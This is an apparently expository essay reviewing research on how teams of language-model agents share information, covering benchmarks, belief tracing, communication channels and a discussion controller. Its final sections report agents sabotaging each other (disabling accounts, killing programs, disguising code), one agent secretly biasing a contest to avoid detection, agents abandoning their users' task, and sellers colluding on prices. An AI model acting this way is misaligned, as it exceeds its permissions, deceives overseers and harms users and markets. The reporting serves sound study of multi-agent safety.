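A language model can reread its whole context window before answering a question. The question may lead a copy of the agent to notice a log line that the original is still overlooking, so the copy answers correctly and the score is too high. The score can also be too low, because an agent may act sensibly on a fact that it fails to mention when asked.

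An accurate answer doesn't guarantee a good decision. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents with different information plan a menu or divide up a list of tasks. Before proposing a plan, each agent writes down its estimate of the full situation, much as a SAGAT question would require. In some runs, the agents also had a solver, a program that calculates the best plan for the situation the agent has estimated.

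When GPT-5.1 agents divided up tasks, the solver's final plans would have earned 96.7% of the maximum possible reward. The agents never submitted those plans unchanged, and the ones they submitted earned 76.1%. A tester who looked only at the estimates would have judged the agents' understanding to be nearly perfect. Wang and colleagues found that the agents tended to redo the calculation themselves and weren't very good at it, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean they secretly believed something else.

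A tester can check more directly by changing a fact. Suppose the coordinator says that version 51 still works with the database and then orders a rollback. The tester makes a second copy and edits its window so that version 51 no longer works. If that copy reports the change correctly but orders the rollback anyway, the coordinator isn't using the fact it reports. The edit has to cover every message that mentions the fact, or the copy will be reacting to a contradiction. (The same doubt applies to the faithfulness of an agent's written reasoning.)

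### Problems that require pooled facts

Testers can use hidden-profile tasks instead of relying on what agents say they know. In these tasks, a group will probably choose wrongly unless its members pool their facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks.

In one task, four agents must decide whether to evacuate a village to West City, East Town or North Hill. They all know that West City is across a bridge and has hotels ready, that East Town is through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire has blocked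 the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the villagers should drive to North Hill. The agents' instructions don't mention that each has different information.

The researchers wrote three tasks, adapted five from experiments on people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 candidates. They kept the 57 candidates on which GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly before any discussion at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own facts.

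They then tested fifteen models, with ten sessions per task. Groups with divided information chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%, but scored 98.1% when it worked alone with all the facts. How well a model did alone did not reliably predict how well it did in groups. Versions of GPT-5 did well with complete information, but in groups they were not substantially better than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

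People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, people with divided information scored 12.5% before a fifteen-minute group chat and 38.5% after it, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 agents improved from 0.8% to 23.3% with divided information and scored 73.3% with all the facts. The people were better at pooling what they knew, even though they did worse than the agents when given all the facts.

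### Failure to disclose

A group might fail because its members never mention the important facts, or because they hear those facts and draw the wrong conclusion. To tell which, Li and colleagues made every agent put all its information into its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The models and facts were the same, and the conclusion was no easier to draw. If poor inference had been the main problem, making the agents share their facts would have helped much less.

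The researchers also tried gentler measures. These are the results for groups of four GPT-4.1 agents:

| Change to the discussion | Number of tasks | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 23.3% |
| Tell agents that their information differs | 3 | 36.7% |
| Tell agents to share all their information | 3 | 46.7% |
| Make one of the four agents a dissenter | 3 | 49.2% |
| None | 18 | 3.7% |
| Add a secretary that summarises each round | 18 | 24.1% |
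| Exchange facts, then decide | 18 | 80.0% |
| Force full disclosure in the first message | 18 | 92.6% |

The secretary could only repeat what agents had already disclosed. It made little difference for GPT-4.1 but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3% to 71.3%. Either its summaries prompted agents to reveal more, or some Gemini groups had already disclosed the facts and weren't using them. Failure to disclose therefore explains GPT-4.1's results better than Gemini's.

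The exchange-then-decide protocol is the most useful of these measures for a builder. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The protocol also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash to 72.7% and the smaller Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%. The experiment didn't test sharing facts and criticising the leading option separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

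Longer discussion did not reliably improve accuracy. On the three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty. Adding one dissenter roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, so anyone who wants to add a dissenter should first test the effect on the model they plan to use.

HiddenBench probably makes disclosure somewhat harder than necessary. Its instructions limit each message to one or two sentences, which may encourage agents to react to the previous speaker instead of listing what they know. Still, mentioning a dam takes only one sentence, and the agent had many turns to do so.

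Larger groups seemed to gain less from discussion. With GPT-4.1, accuracy rose by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four, 6.4 in groups of five, 19.7 in groups of six and 0.6 in groups of seven. However, each size above four had only five tasks, and the tasks differed between sizes. The results are a reason to test a large team before trusting it, but they don't show how quickly performance falls as groups grow.

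HiddenBench tested models from 2025, and later ones may well do better. But most of the newer models in the study scored above 80% when given complete information, and their groups still failed. Better individual reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model has also learned to mention what the others don't know.

Forced disclosure also works best when each agent has only a few facts. The log agent can't usefully paste 4,000 lines into its first message, so it has to choose what to include. It will choose badly if it doesn't know which facts would change the coordinator's decision.

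### Agents that know they have only part of the data

Agents have more reason to share data when the task makes it obvious that none of them has all of it. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split calculations among groups of 2 to 100 agents. In one of the simplest tasks, each agent received part of a list of numbers, and all of them had to report the largest number in the full list. In harder tasks, they had to compute running totals or sort the whole list. The researchers ran 1,620 experiments with 30 tasks and three open models from 2025.

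DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the three models, with 36.9% of its agents giving the right answer on average. Its success rate was 62.0% on tasks where one agent can collect everyone's partial results, but 11.7% on tasks such as sorting, where any agent may need data from any other. In groups of 50 or more, it never succeeded at the hardest tasks.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are good at exchanging information but bad at integrating it, which seems to contradict HiddenBench. Their count of failures is more mixed. Of the runs they classified, 37.2% included an agent that submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others. In one run, an agent contacted 28 of the 100 agents and then submitted a wrong answer. Agents ended with different answers in 29.9% of the classified runs, and only 28.6% included the clearest integration failure, where agents received all the data but still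 calculated wrongly. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

The two benchmarks' results are therefore more alike than the researchers' conclusions. Agents in both often settled on an answer without noticing that they lacked information. In Silo-Bench, exact calculation was also a serious obstacle even once agents had the data, whereas the answers in HiddenBench are easy to work out from the complete facts.

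Liu and colleagues also estimate how much accuracy is lost when a group replaces a single agent that has all the data, but these estimates are unreliable because they conflict with the paper's overall results. The estimates put GPT-OSS-120B's success rate in groups of two at 41% or higher at every difficulty level, while the overall results give an average of 34.4% for the same group size.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues offers a better comparison. It has 180 tasks, and its newest models are GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. The researchers compared groups whose members had different information with single agents that had everything. For the task-allocation problems, they also tested groups in which every member had everything. These are the average rewards without the solver, as percentages of the maximum:

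| Model | Group with divided information | One agent with all information | Group with all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |

The GLM-4.7 results show why the last column is necessary. Groups with divided information scored 19.4 points lower than groups whose agents all had the full information. Comparing the divided groups only with a single fully informed agent would hide this loss, because they did slightly better than that agent. The single agent lacked discussion, which raised scores by 21.0 points. Wang and colleagues think that discussion gave agents a chance to reflect and correct errors. Some of its benefit may have come simply from writing more before deciding, since the researchers had switched off the models' internal reasoning and the single agent decided in one round.

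The form of the information also made a large difference. When the guests' preferences in the menu problems were given as exact numbers, GPT-5.1 groups earned 95.6%, almost as much as a single agent with all the information (96.7%). When the preferences were partially described in words, groups earned 56.0% and single agents 90.7%. Much of that drop came from menus that earned nothing because they broke the rules.

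A test based on results can't show whether a team succeeded for the right reasons. Suppose the coordinator believes that a rollback is always safe. At 14:10 it orders one and fixes the outage, so the team passes. If it acted on the same belief at 14:35, after the old column was gone, it would make things worse. If a lock or a fixed division of work protected the team, its success also doesn't show how it would cope without that protection. When a team fails, the score alone doesn't show which fact was missing, so the tester has to look through the messages or question the agents.

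### Working out beliefs from a transcript

Sometimes the only evidence is a record of what the agents wrote and did. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025) tested whether language models can infer what people believe from such a record. They used six conversations (1,142 utterances) from an experiment in which a director with an incomplete map guided a searcher through a building by voice.

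After each utterance, a model wrote down what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do. The researchers call this record a mental-model trace. Two people also wrote traces from the transcripts alone. The human annotators who wrote the reference traces also had video from the searcher's head camera.

A language model then acted as a judge and looked for four kinds of discrepancy. A contradiction (*B*) means that the searcher and the director have opposing beliefs in the trace. A false belief (*F*) conflicts with the reference trace. An unsupported belief (*U*) has nothing in the reference trace to confirm or refute it. An omission (*O*) is a belief or goal that appears only in the reference trace. For a conversation of *N* utterances, the number of discrepancies per utterance is

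*s* = (*w*_B *B* + *w*_F *F* + *w*_U *U* + *w*_O *O*) / *N*

The weights *w* allow a tester to count some discrepancies as more serious than others, though the researchers set them all to 1. They then rescaled the results:

*S* = 1 − (*s* − *s*_min) / (*s*_max − *s*_min)

The best trace in the study always scores 1 on *S* and the worst always scores 0, so *S* is useful for ranking traces but misleading as a measure of quality. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 1 on a conversation in which the judge found 120 discrepancies in 147 utterances. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0 on another, with 745 discrepancies in 225 utterances.

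The judges were also unreliable. Each model judged its own traces, and Claude judged the human ones as well. When the researchers checked one conversation by hand, o3-mini's judgements were right 87.6% of the time, Gemma's 79.1% and Claude's 72.5%. On the human traces, Claude was right only 52.4% of the time, so the study doesn't show whether the models or the people were better at the task. A contradiction may also reflect opposing beliefs that the searcher and the director actually held, rather than an error in the trace, and someone monitoring a team would want to discover such a disagreement.

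The task was difficult partly because the transcripts left out whatever people saw but did not mention. Groups of AI agents are easier to study because the software can save everything that enters each agent's context window. The tester then knows what reached the coordinator and has to infer only how the coordinator interpreted it. A model doing this job may still assume too much, as Claude's traces contained many beliefs that nothing in the reference traces supported. An observer with the same tendency might read the database agent's announcement about the old column and conclude that the whole team understood it.

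The pattern of messages is even weaker evidence. When Liu and colleagues asked twenty agents for the largest number in their combined data, almost all the messages went to one agent, which is the ideal arrangement. When they asked for a sorted list, nearly every agent messaged every other, which is also roughly what the task requires. A chart of who messaged whom would have made the sorting teams look well coordinated, but agents usually failed on the group of tasks that includes sorting.

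### Testing whether a group is more than its members

Researchers can also test for coordination without interpreting messages. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether their total was too high or too low. They can't talk, see each other's guesses or find out how many agents are playing.

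Identical agents do badly at this. If the total is 20 too high and all ten agents lower their guesses by 5, the next total is 30 too low. If they all then raise their guesses by 5, the total is 20 too high again. Some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs, even though nobody has assigned those roles.

Riedl looked for coordination using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Two agents' current guesses, *X*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ, may help to predict the pair's next guesses, *T*. He divided that predictive information into four parts:

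I(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ; *T*) = unique to *i* + unique to *j* + redundancy + synergy

Redundancy is information that either agent's guess provides on its own, as when two thermometers in one room show the same temperature. Synergy is information that the two guesses provide only together. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, seeing one doesn't help you predict whether they match, but you know once you see both, so the one bit of information about the match is all synergy.

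A second measure concerns the whole group. Let *V*ₜ be the difference between the group's total and the target in round *t*:

score = I(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their contributions are added up. Overlap between the agents lowers the score, because the sum counts the same information several times. The score can therefore be negative even in a group with real synergy. To rule out coincidences, Riedl compared the results with data in which he had shuffled the agents' identities or shifted their guesses in time.

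Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The first gave agents only the rules of the game. The second gave each agent a persona, with details such as an occupation and personality. The third combined personas with an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl found synergy in all three conditions, but the joint guesses of three agents carried significant information about the group's next error only in the third, so only those agents' behaviour was clearly connected to the group's goal.

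The instruction changed the agents' behavior much more than their performance, and the success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl argues that a group needs redundancy to keep its members working toward the same goal and synergy so that they do different things to reach it. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the experiment as a way to check the common claim that a team of agents is greater than the sum of its parts.

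It would be hard to use these measures to judge a single team. On the whole-group measure, only about 3.5% of individual groups gave a significant result at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The strong evidence comes from combining hundreds of groups. Riedl also tried the method on only one game. It needs many rounds of actions that can easily be turned into numbers, and an outage team might make just one important decision in an hour.

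The measures also show only that agents' actions fit together, not that their beliefs are true. If all four agents in the outage team wrongly believe that the bank is at fault, they may divide the work sensibly and respond smoothly to each other, but still spend an hour investigating the bank.

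## Getting information to the agents that need it

Groups of agents often fail because one agent has a decisive fact that never reaches the others. There are four main ways to share it. Agents can message each other directly. They can report to a coordinator, which relays whatever it thinks the others need. They can read and write in a shared workspace, also called a blackboard. Or the software can let one agent read another's state directly, so that neither has to write anything. Any of these channels can carry an agent's reasoning trace as well as its conclusions, and some systems pass internal numerical states, called latent messages, instead of text.

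### What the channels cost

Suppose ten agents each have one piece of news for all the others:

| Channel | Sent in one round | Read by each agent | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 10 × 9 = 90 messages | 9 messages | The sender leaves out an agent that needed the news |
| Separate coordinator | 10 reports in, 10 summaries out | 1 summary | The coordinator drops a detail or some context |
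| Shared workspace | 10 posts | Up to 9 posts | An agent doesn't look, or relies on an old entry |
| Direct sight | Nothing | Whatever the software shows it | The observer sees an action but not the reason for it |

If each of *n* agents sends a direct message to every other agent, one round takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages. Twenty agents would need 380 messages, compared with 40 through a coordinator or 20 posts to a shared workspace.

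The workspace's advantage is smaller than these numbers make it seem. If ten agents all read one another's posts, there are still 90 readings, and each one takes up space in a context window. Software can also copy a direct message to nine recipients, so the sender only has to write it once. A workspace saves reading only if agents can find the entries they need and skip the rest. The entries also stay in the workspace, so an agent that joins an hour late can catch up even if no one knows it needs to.

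A coordinator saves the most reading, but it has to guess what the other agents need, and its questions to them can leave out too much. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments on AgentWebBench, a benchmark in which one agent answers questions by sending queries to agents that can each search a single website. Each query opens a new session, so the receiving agent can't see the original question or what the other websites returned unless the sender includes them.

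The same thing could happen to the invented outage team. At 14:25 the coordinator is planning a rollback for 14:35 and asks the database agent whether version 51 still works with the database. The agent truthfully says yes. If the question had mentioned 14:35, the agent could have said that it was going to delete the old column at 14:30.

Having no channel at all can also be wasteful. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot thirty times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

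### A code repository as a workspace

*An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, September 2026) describes a workspace that came about by accident. The consultancy Thoughtworks had put ten engineers in a room in Barcelona to see how quickly they could build software with AI agents. In four days, they built a practice system that decides which flights a simulated airline should cancel, which aircraft it should swap and where it should put stranded passengers when something goes wrong.

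All the agents worked in one code repository from one specification with numbered sections, and they kept their plans there too, linked to those sections. When the build pipeline, which compiles and tests each change, began having problems, the engineers told the agents to save their work often, combine it with the latest shared version and upload it. The engineers wanted to catch errors early, but the practice also regularly gave every agent the others' updated plans.

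The agents began to use the plans to coordinate. One was writing a checker that tests whether a recovery plan breaks any of the airline's rules, and another was writing the search for possible recovery plans, which needed that checker. Both agents' plans recorded where the two pieces would meet. When one agent marked a line as in progress, the other left it alone. Once the work was finished, the waiting agent could see that it was free to go ahead and could read notes on how the finished part worked. The engineers then used this deliberately. They told the agent working on the checker to watch the repository for a cost model that someone else was building and to integrate it when it arrived, and the agent did so.

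Computer scientists have deliberately built blackboards for decades. Edwards-Alexander traces the idea to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program described in 1980, and to David Gelernter's "tuple space" of 1986. A tuple space is a shared memory where programs leave labelled records for any other program to pick up, without needing to know which program will use them.

The Barcelona workspace didn't last. The frequent uploads overloaded the build pipeline, so the engineers told the agents to upload only larger, finished pieces of work, and the agents stopped getting steady updates. Edwards-Alexander concludes that the workspace should be separate from the code repository. That seems right, since a note that an agent has started a task should reach the others within seconds, while code should wait until it works. He also doubts that he could reliably prompt agents to do this again. His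 account usefully describes how a workspace can work and fail, but he had no second team working without a workspace for comparison, so we can't tell how much the plans helped.

A shared forum didn't guarantee coordination in Anthropic's experiments. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game, with a forum and a common repository. In the largest groups, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) and those running on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes, though their games, like all the others, were bad.

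Engineers directed the Barcelona agents, and the specification numbered every piece of work, so an entry such as "section 12 in progress" meant the same thing to all of them. Anthropic's agents had to invent the game as well as divide up the work. This may explain some of the difference, though nobody has tested it.

When agents barely depend on each other, a workspace may not add much. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Using Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. But the separate agents were confined to the core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Anthropic judged that within the core code, the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, which is a reason to use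 both.

### Seeing a partner, sharing facts and predicting actions

In most systems, an agent that learns more about its partner also learns more about the world, so it is hard to tell which kind of information helped. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds. They gave two language-model agents, a robot and a simulated human, household tasks in virtual homes, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. The agents knew the layout of the rooms and furniture but had to find the objects, and they couldn't send messages.

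Each agent kept a record of where it believed every object was. The researchers could then switch three things on or off:

- **Partner's state.** When both agents were in the same room, each could see what the other was doing, such as "picking apple" or "walking in hallway". It also received whatever its partner could see at that moment.
- **Object knowledge.** When both agents were in the same room, the software merged their records of where objects were and what condition they were in. It didn't indicate which agent had supplied which fact.
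- **Prediction.** Before choosing its own action, each agent had to predict its partner's next one.

That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. The researchers ran all eight on 1,000 tasks with each of four models: Llama 3.1 8B, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. They measured success, the number of simulator steps, and "extraneous effort", which is the proportion of actions that moved objects unnecessarily. These are the results without prediction for the weakest and strongest models:

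| Model and measure | Neither | Partner's state | Object knowledge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, success | 60.9% | 58.8% | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| Llama 8B, wasted effort | 62.3% | 58.5% | 69.6% | 58.5% |
| Llama 8B, steps | 4,214 | 4,022 | 4,914 | 3,781 |
| DeepSeek, success | 82.3% | 83.6% | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek, wasted effort | 38.2% | 28.1% | 34.8% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek, steps | 3,857 | 3,112 | 2,951 | 2,794 |

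Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted effort for all four models. For example, an agent that sees its partner pick up the apple has no reason to fetch it. Gemini's wasted effort fell from 44.3% to 33.0% and Llama 70B's from 39.4% to 36.5%. Sharing object knowledge mainly saved time, because agents no longer searched for things their partner had already found. It shortened Gemini's episodes by 25% and DeepSeek's by 23%, but barely changed the length of Llama 70B's. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point for all three models.

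Llama 8B performed worst when it was given object knowledge alone. Szlatincsán and colleagues call this an attribution failure. The agent's record shows that a cup has moved from the table to the sink, but not that its partner moved it. Stronger models may be able to work this out, but Llama 8B, the weakest, had more facts to reason about and no way to connect them to its partner's work. It replanned more often and duplicated more work. Object knowledge no longer hurt its performance when it could also see its partner's state.

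The experiment didn't test this explanation. A direct test would add a label such as "moved by your partner" to each shared fact and check whether Llama 8B recovers. Labels are easy to add, so they are worth using even without that test. They also help with unreliable sources. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent relied on four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could learn to ignore that scout only because it knew which scout had sent each report.

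Knowing where everything is doesn't stop agents from getting in each other's way. In a further test with the two Llama models, both agents always had a complete and correct record of the objects. When they had this record but couldn't see their partner's state, episodes were 43% shorter than when they had neither, but Llama 8B still wasted 94% as much effort and Llama 70B 86% as much.

Better information didn't change how the agents divided the work either. The robot did between 52% and 61% of the subtasks in every run. It usually finished first, leaving the simulated human to work alone. This was probably because only the human could clean, fill or switch on objects, often after the robot had delivered them. Sharing both kinds of information saved time mainly by shortening the period when the human worked alone.

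### Why prediction made things worse

Telling agents to predict their partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 2.1 and 7.1 percentage points. The exception was Llama 8B with object knowledge alone, which improved from 54.3% to 56.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Agents mentioned their partner far more often in their reasoning, so they did follow the instruction.

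Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the agents commit to their predictions too early. For example, an agent predicts that its partner will take the plates to the kitchen, treats that as settled and does something else. If the partner had other plans, the plates stay on the table. In line with this, prediction usually reduced duplicated work even as it lowered success, so the agents seem to have left too much to each other.

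The predictions were also poor. Even with complete knowledge of the objects, the Llama agents were wrong more than half the time about the type of action their partner would take next, not counting mistakes about which object it would use. Seeing the partner's state helped somewhat. Making predictions lowered DeepSeek's success rate by 7.1 points when it had neither kind of information and by 2.4 points when it had both.

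The prompt with the instruction to predict was also longer and listed the partner's possible actions. Each agent could write at most 250 tokens per planning step, so writing a prediction may have left an agent less room to think about its own action. Another test could raise this limit and ask for several possibilities instead of a single prediction.

The researchers also ran each condition only once. For success rates around 60%, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so DeepSeek's 1.3-point gain from seeing its partner could easily be chance, while Llama 8B's 6.6-point loss from object knowledge probably isn't. The experiments took place in a simulator with perfect perception, no mechanical errors, and instantaneous, lossless channels. A real robot might misidentify what its partner is doing, which would reduce the benefit of seeing the partner's state.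 Seeing that state also gave each agent its partner's current view of the room, so the benefit may have come partly from extra facts about objects.

### Asking what the others know

Even a perfect channel doesn't help if the agent with a fact doesn't think to mention it, and most current models still have this problem. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on hidden-profile tasks with two options, running 400 discussions per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

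One simple remedy is to tell agents to consider what the others know and don't know. Ruan and colleagues designed BASIS to test a similar skill in agents that help people, using 390 cases in which someone's request rests on a mistaken belief. For example, a programmer sees an error about a missing package and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it won't help. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions scored 13 points higher on average when it was prompted to work out what the person believed and use that in its answer. Supplying beliefs copied from unrelated cases lowered the scores of all the models tested, so it matters that the agent has the person's beliefs right.

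An agent that receives work from another agent is in much the same position. If the coordinator wrongly believes that the bank is causing the payment failures, it may ask the deployment agent to reset the connection to the bank. The deployment agent will do so if it only follows instructions, but if it considers why the coordinator wants the reset, it may realise that the coordinator hasn't heard about the release of version 52.

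Ruan and colleagues also tried the idea on groups of agents. They prompted the agents to consider, before each message, what evidence the others might have or lack, and what they might believe and why. The agents also had to keep alternative explanations in mind and use this assessment to choose what to say or ask. On HiddenBench, this raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B from 67.4% to 75.3% and that of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 71.5% to 79.2%. On 53 questions from AgentWebBench, Qwen's score for how closely its answers matched the reference answers rose from 29.6 to 34.9, and DeepSeek's from 41.6 to 45.9.

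These gains are modest. Eight points on HiddenBench is about five of its 65 tasks. The prompt also contained ordinary advice on communication, such as sharing evidence that others may lack and separating observations from interpretations. This advice might have worked just as well without any mention of what others believe.

Thinking about other agents helped here but hurt in the household experiment, possibly because the household agents had to commit to one guess about what their partner would do and had no way to ask. The HiddenBench agents could turn a suspicion into a question or an extra fact. If an agent wrongly suspects that the coordinator hasn't heard about version 52 and mentions it anyway, the only harm is one redundant sentence. This explanation is only a plausible guess, since the models and tasks also differed. It still suggests that prompts should tell agents to use their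 guesses about teammates to decide what to tell or ask them, and to check before leaving work for them to do.

### Deciding who should speak next

Instead of relying on each agent's judgement, a separate controller can manage the discussion. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, designed one for groups that have to choose between a fixed set of answers. It chooses what kind of message the group needs and who should write it, but never supplies evidence itself. In the outage team, the answers might be "the bank" and "version 52". Each round then works like this:

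1. Every agent reads the discussion so far and gives a probability for each answer. Suppose the four agents put the probability that the bank is at fault at 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.45. The average is 0.80.
2. The system calculates six numbers: the group's uncertainty (*H*), the disagreement between agents (*D*), how much the last message repeated (*R*), how much new evidence it contained (*G*), the length of the discussion (*C*) and a warning of premature consensus (*P*).
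3. The controller proposes an action. It can have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, look for new evidence or contribute a useful fact. Some versions can also end the discussion and call a vote.
4. The system tries every available action in a separate copy of the discussion. For a challenge or an explanation, it picks the agent whose probabilities differ most from the average. For the other two, it picks the agent that has spoken least. That agent writes a message, and all the agents update their probabilities.
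5. The system compares the copies. If the proposed action did nearly as well as the best one, the system accepts it. Otherwise it uses the best one.
6. The message from the chosen copy becomes part of the real discussion, and the next round begins. At the end, each agent votes. If there is a tie, the agents' confidence decides it.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the average probabilities, scaled so that 1 means the group has no preference. When the averages are 0.80 and 0.20, it is 0.72. The warning of premature consensus applies only early in the discussion, and only if the leading answer's average probability is above 0.70 and the last message had an evidence score below 0.30. It then equals that probability times (1 − *G*). If *G* is 0.2, the warning is 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.64. The simplest controller, which follows fixed rules, would respond to this high confidence and weak evidence by requiring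 the agent that gave 0.45 to write a challenge. If that is the deployment agent, it could then mention that the failures began when version 52 went live.

To compare the copies, the system combines the six numbers into one score, where lower is better:

*J* = α_H *H* + α_D *D* + α_R *R* − α_G *G* + α_C *C* + α_P *P*

The researchers set the weights α in advance. The "regret" of an action is its *J* minus the lowest *J* among the copies. If the challenge leads to a *J* of 0.42 and the best alternative to 0.37, the challenge's regret is 0.05.

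The system uses a method called conformal prediction to set the limit on acceptable regret from earlier discussions. Suppose 19 of them reached the same round. The system sorts the regrets of the controller's 19 proposals and takes the 18th smallest as the limit. If a new discussion is comparable to the old ones, its proposal's regret is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the limit.

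That guarantee covers only one round at a time, and it applies to the score *J*, which doesn't measure whether the agents are right. Four agents that confidently agree on the wrong answer can have an excellent score. The check also takes a lot of computation. With four agents and four actions, each round requires four trial messages and sixteen updated sets of probabilities, and the system throws away three-quarters of them. Since it has tried every action by then, it could use the best one every time.

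On HiddenBench, the rule-following controller averaged 83% across twelve models, compared with 26% for groups whose members spoke in a fixed order. Agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them averaged 70%. On invented travel-planning tasks, the controller raised accuracy from 50% to 65%.

The 26% may make the improvement look larger than it is. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 38% in Babu and colleagues' fixed-order discussions, but 71.5% on the same benchmark in Ruan and colleagues' ordinary discussions, which also used a fixed order. Differences in prompts, discussion length or scoring could explain the gap. Consilience reached 96% with that model, so it probably helps, but by less than its own comparison suggests.

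Most of the benefit seems to come from the simpler parts. Without the regret check, the rule-following controller averaged 82% on the same twelve models. Choosing speakers by the rules in step 4 was only slightly better than taking turns. When the researchers removed actions one at a time, accuracy fell most when agents couldn't ask a quiet agent for a fact (by 4.6 points on average) or search for new evidence (3.8 points). A builder could start with those two actions and add the rest only if tests show that they help enough to be worth including.

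### Agents with conflicting instructions

The agents described so far all had the same goal, but Anthropic also tested agents with different goals. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite a Python program on a shared machine, each in a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

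The agents soon noticed that someone was changing their work and assumed it was deliberate obstruction. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, or when all but one gave up. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had locked the others out and later reversed the lockout.

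More accurate facts about the code wouldn't have prevented this. All three agents could see that the program was now in Rust, and two of them would still have had instructions to change it. The agents that made peace had realised that the others were following different instructions and weren't hostile. They left apologies and explanations in files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. Anthropic reports no runs in which the agents knew each other's instructions from the start, so the experiment can't show how much of the fighting came from not knowing them and how much from the conflict between them.

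Knowing the others' aims still didn't settle which language to use. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version ran best. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and it warned itself in its reasoning not to get caught doing this. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned the job their users had given them. Under Anthropic's definition, any settlement that all the agents accept counts as a truce, but the users hadn't agreed to this one.

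A channel that lets agents resolve conflicts can also help them collude. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same goods and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that developers will have trouble avoiding both conflict and collusion, because agents that pursue their own instructions too eagerly may fight even when they are supposed to cooperate, while agents that readily defer to a group may collude.

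### Choosing a channel

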